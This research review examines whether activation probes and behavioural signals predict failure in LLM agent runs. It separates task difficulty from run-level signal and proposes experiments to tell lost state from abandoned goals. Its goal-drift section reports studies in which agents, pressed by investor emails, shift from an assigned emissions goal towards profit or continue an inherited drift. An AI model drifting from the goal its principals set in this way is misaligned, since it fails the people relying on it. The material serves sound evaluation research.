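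In a real benchmark, w is very small. With one model and equally many runs of every task, w is at most one divided by the number of tasks, which is 1% for the 100 tasks in TextCraft. A probe that improved from random guessing to perfect discrimination within tasks would therefore raise its pooled score by at most 0.005. The 0.86 in round 1 is thus almost no evidence of this ability. For Laguna's runs in the data of Silva and colleagues, w is only about 0.07%.

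Task difficulty can also produce pooled scores as high as those of published failure predictors, which Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues put at 0.85 to 0.94. On 80,036 runs by SWE-agent, a software repair program, a predictor that used only the failure rate of a task's other runs scored 0.945. On LiveClawBench, which covers ten kinds of work, the same information gave a score of 0.894. Adding everything in the current run, up to its last step, raised the LiveClawBench score to 0.923.

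### The same test on activations

The team then replayed the coding runs that Silva and colleagues had collected on SWE-bench Verified, in which two models each attempted every task ten times. They recorded activations from four layers at the last token the agent wrote in turns 1, 3, 5 and 10, and trained linear probes to predict whether the run would fail.

Averaged over these combinations of turn and layer, the within-task AUROC was 0.509 for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 0.513 for Laguna-XS.2. Only one combination, at 0.551 for Qwen, was significantly above chance after correction for multiple tests. The method worked in control tests, scoring 1.000 when given an artificial feature that encoded the outcome and staying near chance with noise or shuffled labels.

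Probes on the same activations identified the repository with an AUROC of up to 1.00 and predicted the length of the run with an R² of up to 0.98. In predicting failure, a baseline with three measures of length (the token position, its logarithm and the number of turns) beat the best activation probe by 0.029 to 0.093 in pooled AUROC, but its within-task AUROC was close to chance, at 0.502 to 0.503. Length at a fixed early turn probably reflects the task, since some issues have longer descriptions and some repositories have longer files.

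### Checkpoints that reveal how long the run will be

Run length can also leak into a prediction through the choice of when to make it. For example, if every prediction is made when the run is 25% complete, a run with ten turns so far will last 40 turns. A predictor working live couldn't use this, because nobody knows yet when the run will end.

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues measured the effect with a published method that summarises a run as a sequence of simple states. The method scored 0.630 when applied 25% of the way through each run, but 0.566 when applied at a fixed turn, with a similar number of turns to read. Final length alone scored 0.614, so most of the advantage at the 25% point probably came from leaked information about run length. Any reading whose position depends on when the run ends has the same weakness, including one taken three steps before the end.

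Taking readings at fixed turns creates a different problem, because short runs end before the later readings. To control for this, the team followed the same 63,657 SWE-agent runs from turn 1 to turn 10.

### How strong is the null result?

The activation result covers two models and the first ten turns of runs that typically last more than 50. To save memory, the team also excluded runs longer than 16,000 tokens, which reduced the number of Laguna's tasks with both successful and failed runs from 203 to 142. Long runs give an agent the most opportunity to lose track of its environment, so the study provides little evidence on whether losing track late in a run predicts failure.

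The training method may also have caused the probes to miss a weak signal. The team trained each probe on runs from many tasks together, so the probe could lower its error most by learning which tasks are hard. It could do this and still miss a direction that separates good and bad runs of the same task.

The test could also miss small effects. The standard error of Laguna's within-task AUROC was 0.0193. A test at the usual 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 2.80 standard errors, which here is 0.054 above chance. The study would therefore probably have found a within-task AUROC of 0.554 but could easily have missed one of 0.53. Since the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, detecting 0.53 equally reliably would take about 460 tasks with both outcomes instead of 142.

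Behavioural signals get stronger later in a run. In the SWE-agent runs that the team followed from turn 1 to turn 10, within-task AUROC rose from 0.509 to 0.598. For the coding runs with recorded activations, behavioural features reached 0.656, but only once the predictor had seen the full run. Weaker agents' failures were also easier to predict. Across the 17 models on LiveClawBench, the weakest had a within-task AUROC of 0.832, while the two strongest had 0.444 and 0.490. The team treats this as a correlation because the models differ in more than ability.

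Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Continue or Restart?*, found the same weak early signal in 147,002 coding runs, some of them from a collection that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also used. Their predictors used the transcript rather than the activations, but the team trained some of them specifically to separate good and bad runs of the same task. One of these, a small language model trained on pairs of successful and failed attempts, had a within-task AUROC of 0.50 after 20,000 tokens, with an interval from 0.48 to 0.51. By then, 88% of the agents in the main collection had run tests and 33% had edited code.

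A simpler predictor reached 0.54 at 40,000 tokens and 0.56 at 60,000, when only 23% of the runs were still going. Even the overlap between an agent's final edits and the correct fix gave only 0.62. An early probe has little chance of doing much better than 0.62 unless the activations contain information about the outcome that isn't in the finished edits.

In replays of Laguna's runs, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that stopping runs predicted to fail helped only once the within-task AUROC reached about 0.84 to 0.93. Recognising hard tasks is still useful for deciding where to allocate computation, but Srinivasan and colleagues point out that filtering out hopeless tasks before a run starts also saves the tokens the run would use before being stopped.

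### The same pattern in reasoning problems

Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, reached a similar result for models solving mathematics problems without an environment. Bulut used the same decomposition and noted that w is zero when a study has only one attempt per problem. Even a high AUROC from such a study includes no comparisons between attempts at the same problem.

The main test used a public collection of 128 problems, each attempted 256 times by R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. After four generated tokens, a probe predicted whether the answer would be correct with a pooled AUROC of 0.849, close to an earlier published result. Bulut then tested whether the same probe could distinguish correct from incorrect attempts at the same problem, using the 22 problems with enough of both. Its AUROC was 0.496, and it remained indistinguishable from chance at all ten points tested, up to 512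 tokens.

The pooled score fell too, to 0.586 after 16 tokens and about 0.55 from 32 tokens on. Bulut suggests that the last token's activation at first carries information about the problem, which then fades. That information didn't distinguish failed attempts from successful ones, so the falling score doesn't show that the model was losing information it needed.

Bulut also looked for signals that the original probe might have missed. Subtracting each problem's average activation before training the probe raised the within-problem score to 0.556 at 32 tokens. Separate probes for each problem worked well on three of the 22 problems, scoring 0.78 to 0.92 after four tokens, but those three accounted for only 84 of the 2,178 failures. In two of them, the failed attempts were four to six times shorter than the successful ones because the model had answered without reasoning first. So an early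 signal can exist when a model fails in a distinctive way, even if most failures lack one.

### Which positive results survive?

The results that hold up within tasks are mostly modest and come from behaviour: the rising signal in SWE-agent runs, the late signal in coding transcripts, and the more predictable failures of weak agents. The only activation results that hold up are Bulut's on a small set of mathematics problems and the single score of 0.551 for Qwen.

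*Goal-Drift Probes*, *From Actions to Understanding* and Ruan and colleagues report no within-task scores, so their positive results could partly or wholly reflect task difficulty. *Goal-Drift Probes* is somewhat less open to this explanation, because its probe worked on types of task it was not trained on. But tasks of the same type also differ in difficulty, such as in how many cupboards the agent must search before it finds the object. The rise from 0.591 to 0.896 in WebShop is perhaps the best candidate for a signal about the run itself, since the shopper's request stays the same between rounds. But the first search results might only make a difficult request easier to recognise.

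In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) compared each step's activation with the average over a customer-service agent's successful runs, and scored each run by its most unusual step. This score separated failed from successful runs with an AUROC of 0.787, compared with 0.640 for transcript length. After they removed the part of the score that length could predict, the AUROC was 0.679. The score uses the whole run, so it detects failure only after the run ends. They also did not correct for task, and only 64 of the 660 runs succeeded. If those came mainly from easy tasks, an unusual activation might just indicate a harder request.

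Their data also show why "in advance" can be hard to define. Only 66 of the 596 failures (11%) contained a step that made the goal unreachable. In the rest, the agent stopped or handed the task to a human while it could still have succeeded. Failure in those runs was not certain until then, so a warning can only be early relative to that moment.

The runs of Ruan and colleagues could settle much of this without new experiments, because every TextCraft task has eight attempts and every WebShop task has four. The precision would be good enough to test a strong signal. For a score unrelated to the outcome, the within-task AUROC varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of

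√(Σ_u P_u N_u (P_u + N_u + 1) / 12) / Σ_u P_u N_u.

If 60 of the TextCraft tasks had four failures and four successes each, the standard error of the mean within-task AUROC would be 0.028, and the test would usually detect a within-task AUROC of about 0.58. If the AUROC of 0.86 in round 1 mainly reflected how individual runs were going, the test would clearly detect it.

Researchers can test fading state the same way, with the state probe's reading as the predictor. If the reading at step 15 were lower in runs that later fail, neither difficulty nor step number could explain the gap, because both would be the same in the failed and successful runs.

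## How could lost state be told apart from a lost goal?

No published study appears to have tested whether a state probe's accuracy predicts that an agent will later abandon a subgoal. The test proposed below combines parts that other studies have tried separately.

The nearest study is *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, in which GPT-OSS-20B had to fetch a key and open a door on a 9 × 9 grid. The study combined state probes with a second model, which inferred from the agent's choices how much it valued each state. Let q(s) be the probability that the probes give to state s, g(s) the inferred value of s, and T(s, a) the state that action a leads to. The gap measures how far the agent's action a_t falls short of the best action for the decoded state:

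R = max_a E_q[g(T(s, a))] − E_q[g(T(s, a_t))].

A large R means the action fits poorly with the state the probes decode and the values inferred for the agent. R averaged 0.467 when the model had to move without reasoning and 0.268 after it had reasoned, even though the decoded state became less precise. The inferred values are unreliable, though. They predicted only 29.2% of new moves without reasoning and 45.2% with it, compared with 25% for guessing among the four moves. The prompt also showed the whole grid at every step, so the agent had nothing to remember.

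One of the study's results does resemble an early warning. At many points in the model's reasoning, the study separately asked the model about the grid. It then tested whether the answers helped predict when the model's preferred move would change from a best move to a worse one within the next three sentences. Including the answers raised the area under the precision–recall curve, which is higher when warnings are often right and miss few cases, from 0.273 to 0.334. But the correctness of any answer changed only 14 times in 682 such changes of move, so the warning probably came more from the model's uncertainty about the facts than from errors about them.

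### Scoring abandonment

In a simulated house, a program can check at every step whether the agent has abandoned a subgoal that is still unfinished, needed and reachable. Take the subgoal of opening the locked chest, and suppose the agent's task is to deliver a letter that is inside. The agent abandons the subgoal at the first step where all of these conditions hold:

1. The chest is still shut.
2. A planner finds no way to deliver the letter without opening the chest.
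3. The planner does find a way to open the chest and deliver the letter in the steps that remain.
4. The agent has already named the subgoal or acted on it.
5. None of the agent's next five actions serves the subgoal.

The fifth condition could easily make lost state predict abandonment by definition. Suppose an action serves the subgoal only if it shortens the true route to an open chest. An agent that has lost track of the drawer and searches the kitchen cupboards doesn't shorten that route, so it would count as having abandoned the chest. A safer rule counts an action as pursuit if it would be on the shortest route for some possible location of the key. Under this rule, opening a cupboard counts but washing a plate doesn't. The rule may date abandonment a few steps late, because walking almost anywhere could be part of a search.

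Suppose the agent finds the chest locked at step 24. The score then depends on what happens next:

| What happens next | Score |
|---|---|
| The agent searches the cupboards for the key | Still pursuing |
| It washes dishes for three steps, then goes to the drawer | Short pause |
| It washes dishes for ten steps, then goes to the drawer | Deferred |
| It washes dishes until the run ends at step 60 | Abandoned at step 25 |
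| It finds a copy of the letter and leaves the chest shut | Sensibly replaced |
| It sees someone carry the chest out of the house | Impossible |
| It washes dishes for two steps, and the run ends | Unknown |

The planner should use only what the agent could know. If the copy of the letter is in a cupboard the agent has never opened, the agent still needs the chest. *STOCKTAKE* (2026) applies the same principle to agents that must infer hidden changes, such as a failing supplier, from noisy signs. It compares them with a reference policy that has no more information than they do, so it doesn't penalise them for unavoidable ignorance.

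*LADDER* (2026), a benchmark of robot tasks with up to ten subgoals, shows that a program can do this kind of scoring. The program checks each subgoal in the simulator and traces many of the unfinished ones to a decision by the controlling system. The system may have wrongly judged the subgoal done, put it off and never returned, stopped issuing commands, or never reached it. On the largest set of tasks, the PSP-Agent system left 22.3% of all subgoals unfinished because it moved on too soon and 4.0% because it stopped early.

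Moving on too early fits the definition of abandonment, but the system does it because it is wrong about the state and treats an unfinished subgoal as finished. This may be the most direct way for a wrong record of the state to cause abandonment. A study should therefore probe for whether the chest is open as well as where the key is, and report cases of moving on too early separately.

### What the goal-drift studies found

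Much of the behavioural evidence on goal loss comes from a simulated investment fund. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, gave agents a goal such as minimising the emissions of the companies they invested in. They then pressed the agents to pursue profit instead, for example through emails from unhappy investors. Let φ_b be the share of the available money that an agent puts into stocks that fit its goal without this pressure, and φ_e the share with it. The drift score is

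max(0, φ_b − φ_e),

so a fall from 80% to 60% gives 0.2.

In a harder version, the agent had to pursue profit for a while as a means to its real goal of cutting emissions, then return to that goal. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of profit-seeking. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept a drift score of zero in all 240 runs, some with 64 such steps. Agents were generally worse at selling stocks that no longer fitted the goal than at buying ones that did. Failing to sell resembles abandoning a subgoal more than buying the wrong stock does, because the agent leaves something undone.

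Arike and colleagues tested two explanations for goal drift. One is that the goal loses influence as more text separates it from the current step (token distance). The other is that the agent continues whatever behaviour fills its context (pattern-matching). To test token distance, they replaced the profit-seeking phase with a message of the same length that repeated a single token. Drift was much lower in nearly every case, so distance alone explains little. To test pattern-matching, they kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's replies with random strings, and drift rose with the number of these replies. However, an agent that copies random strings can't use its trading tools, which also counts as drift in the score, so the result doesn't show that an agent would continue to pursue a rival goal in the same way. The researchers call this evidence only suggestive.

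Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the experiment with models from 2025. They scored each step t separately, so that an agent could recover:

drift_t = 0.5 − 0.5 (S_t − M_t) / B_t,

where S_t is the money in stocks that fit the goal, M_t the money in stocks that conflict with it, and B_t the total budget. The newer models hardly drifted in 30 steps under pressure. But when they took over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted, several of them continued in the wrong direction, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently recovered. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning typically seemed to identify the right goal but struggled to pursue it. In a simulated emergency room, where agents ordered a queue of patients, most models recovered from the inherited drift, so the effect depends on the task.

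After the longest inherited histories, most models put new money into the right stocks but didn't sell the old ones. The models may have neglected part of their goal or lost track of what they owned. Arike and colleagues found evidence that complicated portfolios did not fully explain such failures in their own runs. Neither team probed activations for the agents' holdings.

In the brass key example, the agent works in the kitchen for twenty steps before it reaches the chest. It might then go back to tidying by pattern-matching on those steps, even if its activations still encode both the key's location and the subgoal. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review, describes agents failing long web tasks mainly by losing track of the objective and repeating themselves, although the relevant information was still in the context. That diagnosis comes from transcripts, in which a lost goal, lost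 state and a copied pattern can all look the same.

Arjmandi (2026), in *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes*, tried to separate two kinds of drift by experiment. In binding drift, the agent has its goal but connects it to the wrong object. In commitment drift, the goal is missing from the agent's later contexts. Arjmandi built a game-playing agent with a safeguard against each. The safeguard against binding drift lists every goal with its objects at each turn, and the one against commitment drift stores a plan for the agent to consult. Switching off the stored plan raised the abandonment score from 0 to 1 but left the wrong-object score at 0.

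The contrast is less informative than it looks. When the agent had no stored plan, the program scored it against a plan compiled in the background, which the agent never saw. Failing to follow an unseen plan is weak evidence of giving up, which is why the fourth condition above requires that the agent has started on the subgoal. Other code in the system prevented wrong-object errors whether or not the support was on, so the wrong-object half of the experiment couldn't show an effect. The abandonment result also comes from two runs of one game, and no run in the project completed a level.

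### Four cases

A state probe and a goal probe together distinguish four cases at the locked chest:

| Key's location | Subgoal of opening the chest | What the agent probably does |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | Intact | Fetches the key, unless it fails to act on what it has |
| Lost | Intact | Searches the cupboards or tries to force the lock |
| Intact | Lost | Returns to the kitchen, but can say where the key is if asked |
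| Lost | Lost | Returns to the kitchen, and can't say where the key is |

An agent may also move between these cases. If it loses the key's location, searches without finding the key and gives up, it ends in the last row. So does an agent that drops the subgoal and then stops tracking the key. A reading taken only at the end can't show whether the agent lost the location or the subgoal first.

Arghal and colleagues compared single moves with the decoded grid to try to tell a faulty map from a missing goal, but they had no separate probe for whether the agent was still pursuing its goal.

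A goal probe is harder to train than a state probe, because no simulator records what an agent is trying to do. The goal in the prompt is a poor label, because a probe trained on it might indicate that the goal is intact even when the agent isn't pursuing it. The agents that Menon and colleagues studied could apparently identify the right goal while failing to pursue it. A better label is the subgoal the agent goes on to complete, taken from steps where it is clearly making progress. The training runs should also include agents in the same house with different subgoals, so that the probe can't predict the subgoal from the surroundings.

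*Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) offers some support for this approach. Its six-layer transformer was trained on recordings of goal-directed behaviour in a grid world, without subgoal labels. Linear probes could still identify the current subgoal, with accuracy rising from 30% to about 50% around the middle of the network. These probes are much less reliable than those for an Othello board, which are nearly perfect.

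In *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) sorted errors in a similar way without using activations. They studied fast models that choose an agent's next action from a list without writing any reasoning. In 644 situations from ALFWorld, they asked each model separately about the relevant facts, the next subgoal and the next action. JEV, a commercial model, chose the wrong action 183 times. In 41% of these cases it got every fact right but named the wrong subgoal, and in another 37% it got both the facts and the subgoal right. In the other 22% it got at least one fact wrong.

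JEV was continuing histories that scripted players had produced, so naming the wrong subgoal doesn't mean it had abandoned one. Still, the 37% suggest that many failures may involve neither lost state nor a lost goal. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports a similar problem in games. A hidden variable remained decodable in the layers where the model formed its action, but the model earned less than it could have by acting on the decoded value.

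GPT-6.1 chose the right action in 95.3% of the ALFWorld situations but gave the expected answer about the next subgoal in only 35.2%. Its decisions evidently didn't follow the subgoals as the benchmark defined them, so a goal probe trained on such subgoal labels would indicate that the agent had lost its goal when it hadn't.

Calling the state intact also assumes that the probes cover everything the decision requires. Li, Krishnan and Padman give a test of this that doesn't involve the model. Let S be a group of situations in which the goal and all the probed facts are the same, and let G(s) be the set of correct actions in situation s. The probed facts are sufficient for that group only if

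∩_{s∈S} G(s) ≠ ∅,

which means that at least one action is correct in every situation in the group. The key's location fails this test by itself. An agent standing at the desk should open the drawer, while one in the kitchen should walk to the desk. The agent's own position therefore has to be among the probed facts.

### A model of when agents give up

A discrete-time hazard model can test whether a decline in decodable state predicts abandonment. Divide each run into blocks of three steps, and take the probe readings just before each block, always at the same point in the agent's cycle. Let h_b be the probability that the agent abandons the subgoal during block b, given that it hasn't done so before and that the first four conditions hold. The model is

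log[h_b / (1 − h_b)] = α_task + f_b + γ·x_b + βN_b + δU_b + ηG_b.

The left side is the log-odds of abandonment. The terms on the right are:

- **α_task** is a separate constant for each task, which absorbs the task's difficulty.
- **f_b** is a separate constant for each block, which absorbs any general change in risk as the run goes on.
- **x_b** describes the visible text, such as how recently it mentioned the key or the chest, how many attempts have failed, and how many of the last ten steps the agent spent on other work. The last of these allows for pattern-matching.
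- **N_b** is the decline in how well the probes read the facts that the subgoal needs.
- **U_b** is the same decline for facts that the subgoal doesn't need.
- **G_b** is the decline in the goal probe's reading.

The coefficients γ, β, δ and η say how strongly each of the last four is linked to abandonment.

Floor-corrected accuracy describes a whole set of runs, so single readings need a counterpart:

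m = log p_probe(true value) − log p_cues(true value),

where p_cues comes from a classifier that sees only simple cues, such as the latest words and the step number. N_b is the value of m at, say, step 6, when the sentence about the drawer is no longer the latest observation, minus its value now. Suppose the probe's probability for "drawer" falls from 0.9 to 0.3 while the cues stay at 0.5. Then N_b = ln 3 ≈ 1.10. If β were 0.5, this decline would multiply the odds of abandonment by about 1.73. A risk of 5% per block would become 8.4%, and over five blocks the total risk would rise from 23% to 35%.

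Because each task has its own constant, β depends on differences between runs of the same task, a test that most failure probes have yet to pass. Estimating β requires many repeated runs. When each task has only a few runs, estimating all the constants can bias β. Conditional logistic regression avoids this bias by comparing runs within each task without estimating the constants. Tasks in which no run abandons the subgoal contribute nothing to the estimate of β.

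The probes should be trained on other tasks, since probes trained on this one might learn to recognise its failing runs. The training data should include successful and failed runs. Otherwise, a low reading might only mean that the activations in failing runs differ from those the probe was trained on.

Controlling for the visible text can hide a real effect. For example, an agent that loses track of the key's location may write "I can't find the key" and then give up, and that sentence is part of how the loss leads to abandonment. It is therefore better to fit the model twice, once with only the text from before the decline, to estimate the whole association, and once with all the text, to test whether the activations add anything to what a reader of the transcript could predict.

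Comparing N_b with U_b tests whether the decline is specific to facts the subgoal needs. Suppose the agent also left a blue mug on a shelf at step 3 and never needs it again. If the readings for the key and the mug fall together, something general is getting worse, perhaps only the probe. If the decline in the key's reading predicts abandonment and the decline in the mug's doesn't, the link is specific to what the subgoal needs. The two facts should match in age, in how often they are mentioned and in how well the probe decodes them at the start. The mug should be the needed object in half the tasks, so that differences between keys and mugs can't explain the result.

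### Restating the fact or the goal

Predicting abandonment doesn't show what causes it, so the study also needs interventions. Save each run at step 20, before the agent reaches the chest, and continue it many times from the same point. One group of copies gets no extra text, and each of the others gets one sentence of about the same length:

- The brass key is in the desk drawer.
- You still need to open the locked chest.
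- The blue mug is on the kitchen shelf.

An earlier system, *StateAct* (2024), has its agent restate the goal and record its location and inventory at every turn. This combines the two remedies, which this experiment has to keep separate.

Restating a fact can help even when the model never lost it. Li, Krishnan and Padman generated situations in which four facts and an ordered list of rules determined the right action. JEV answered almost every question about the facts correctly, but chose the right action only 79.1% of the time. Restating the four facts in the prompt raised this to 97.4%, while adding four irrelevant facts lowered it to 75.1%. The model apparently had trouble combining facts scattered through a long history, and the reminder put them in one place.

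A reminder of the goal can also work as a new instruction. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, adding a sentence that endorsed the model's second-choice move usually made that move its first choice. The rate ranged from 62.5% when the model was most confident to 100% when it was least confident, compared with 9.6% when the added sentence was neutral. A sentence about the chest might similarly redirect an agent that had never lost the subgoal.

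The useful test is therefore whether a reminder helps more in runs where the corresponding reading is low. This takes far more data than testing whether it helps at all. Suppose that restating the key's location lowers abandonment from 30% to 15% in runs with a low reading, and that abandonment in the other runs is 15% with or without the reminder. Detecting the drop in the low-reading runs with 80% probability takes about 240 continuations, split between those with the reminder and those without. Detecting that the reminder helps more in those runs than in the others takes about 830. The continuations should come from many different saved runs, because continuations of the same run resemble one another.

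Accurate reminders can sometimes lower accuracy. In the ALFWorld situations, adding the relevant facts raised JEV's accuracy by 5.3 points, adding the next subgoal raised it by 16.3, and adding both raised it by 21.3. But when the agent had seen one needed object and not another, adding the facts cut Gemma-4-31B's accuracy from 65.9% to 34.1%. The facts included a list of places the agent hadn't visited, and the model searched those places instead of fetching the object it had already seen. For the brass key, the reminder should therefore be a single sentence, not a full list of what is in the house.

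The last intervention edits the activations instead of the text, adding the probe's direction for "drawer" in some copies and a random direction of the same size in others. If only the first edit prevented abandonment, that would be better evidence than any reminder could provide, because the agent would have received no new instruction. A failed edit would be much weaker evidence, because activation edits may have little effect on behavior. In the key-and-door grid, adding a direction associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as a random direction. Replacing the model's whole activations over a window of up to 12 tokens produced the intended move in only 20.8%.

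### If the agent drops the goal first

The main alternative to the hypothesis is the reverse order, in which the agent first gives up on the chest and then stops tracking the key because it no longer needs it. Li, Cao and Cheung's container experiments make this plausible, because the activations at the last token mostly encoded what the next actions required. Two other possibilities are that everything becomes harder to decode as the transcript grows, and that the agent is continuing its recent behaviour.

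| Explanation | What declines first | Facts the subgoal doesn't need | Restating the key's location | Restating the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost state causes abandonment | The key's location | Stay level | Helps, most when its reading is low | Helps less |
| The agent drops the goal, then stops tracking the key | The subgoal | Stay level | Helps little | Helps, and the key's reading recovers |
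| Everything degrades | Both together | Decline too | Helps partly | Helps partly |
| The agent continues its recent behaviour | Neither | Stay level | Helps little | May help by breaking the pattern |

The sentence about the mug should help only in the last row, provided that any kind of interruption can break the pattern. Editing the activations towards "drawer" should help mainly in the first row.

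The hazard model can't reliably separate the first two rows. If the agent drops the goal first, adding the goal probe's reading to the model should shrink β. But if that probe is noisy, the state reading will partly act as a second measure of the goal, and β will stay above zero even though lost state had no effect.

The timing of the probe readings can also mislead. Suppose the agent drops the subgoal at step 15 and stops tracking the key at step 17. If the goal probe takes four steps to register the change and the state probe takes one, the goal reading will change at step 19 and the state reading at step 18. The agent will then seem to have lost track of the key before it dropped the subgoal.

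A more direct test is to cancel the goal. At step 10, the experimenter tells the agent in half of the copies that it no longer needs the letter, and gives the other half an unrelated message of the same length. Comparing the key's reading between the two groups shows how far and how fast it falls when the agent no longer needs the key. If the fall is as steep as in runs where the agent abandons the chest by itself, the decline in those runs is not evidence that the agent lost the state before it lost the goal.

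The opposite manipulation is to delete the key's location from the transcript in some copies and keep the instruction to deliver the letter. If these agents search the house and only later give up, lost state can lead to abandonment, but a period of searching should come first. Lost state is then a less likely cause in ordinary runs where agents go back to the kitchen without searching.
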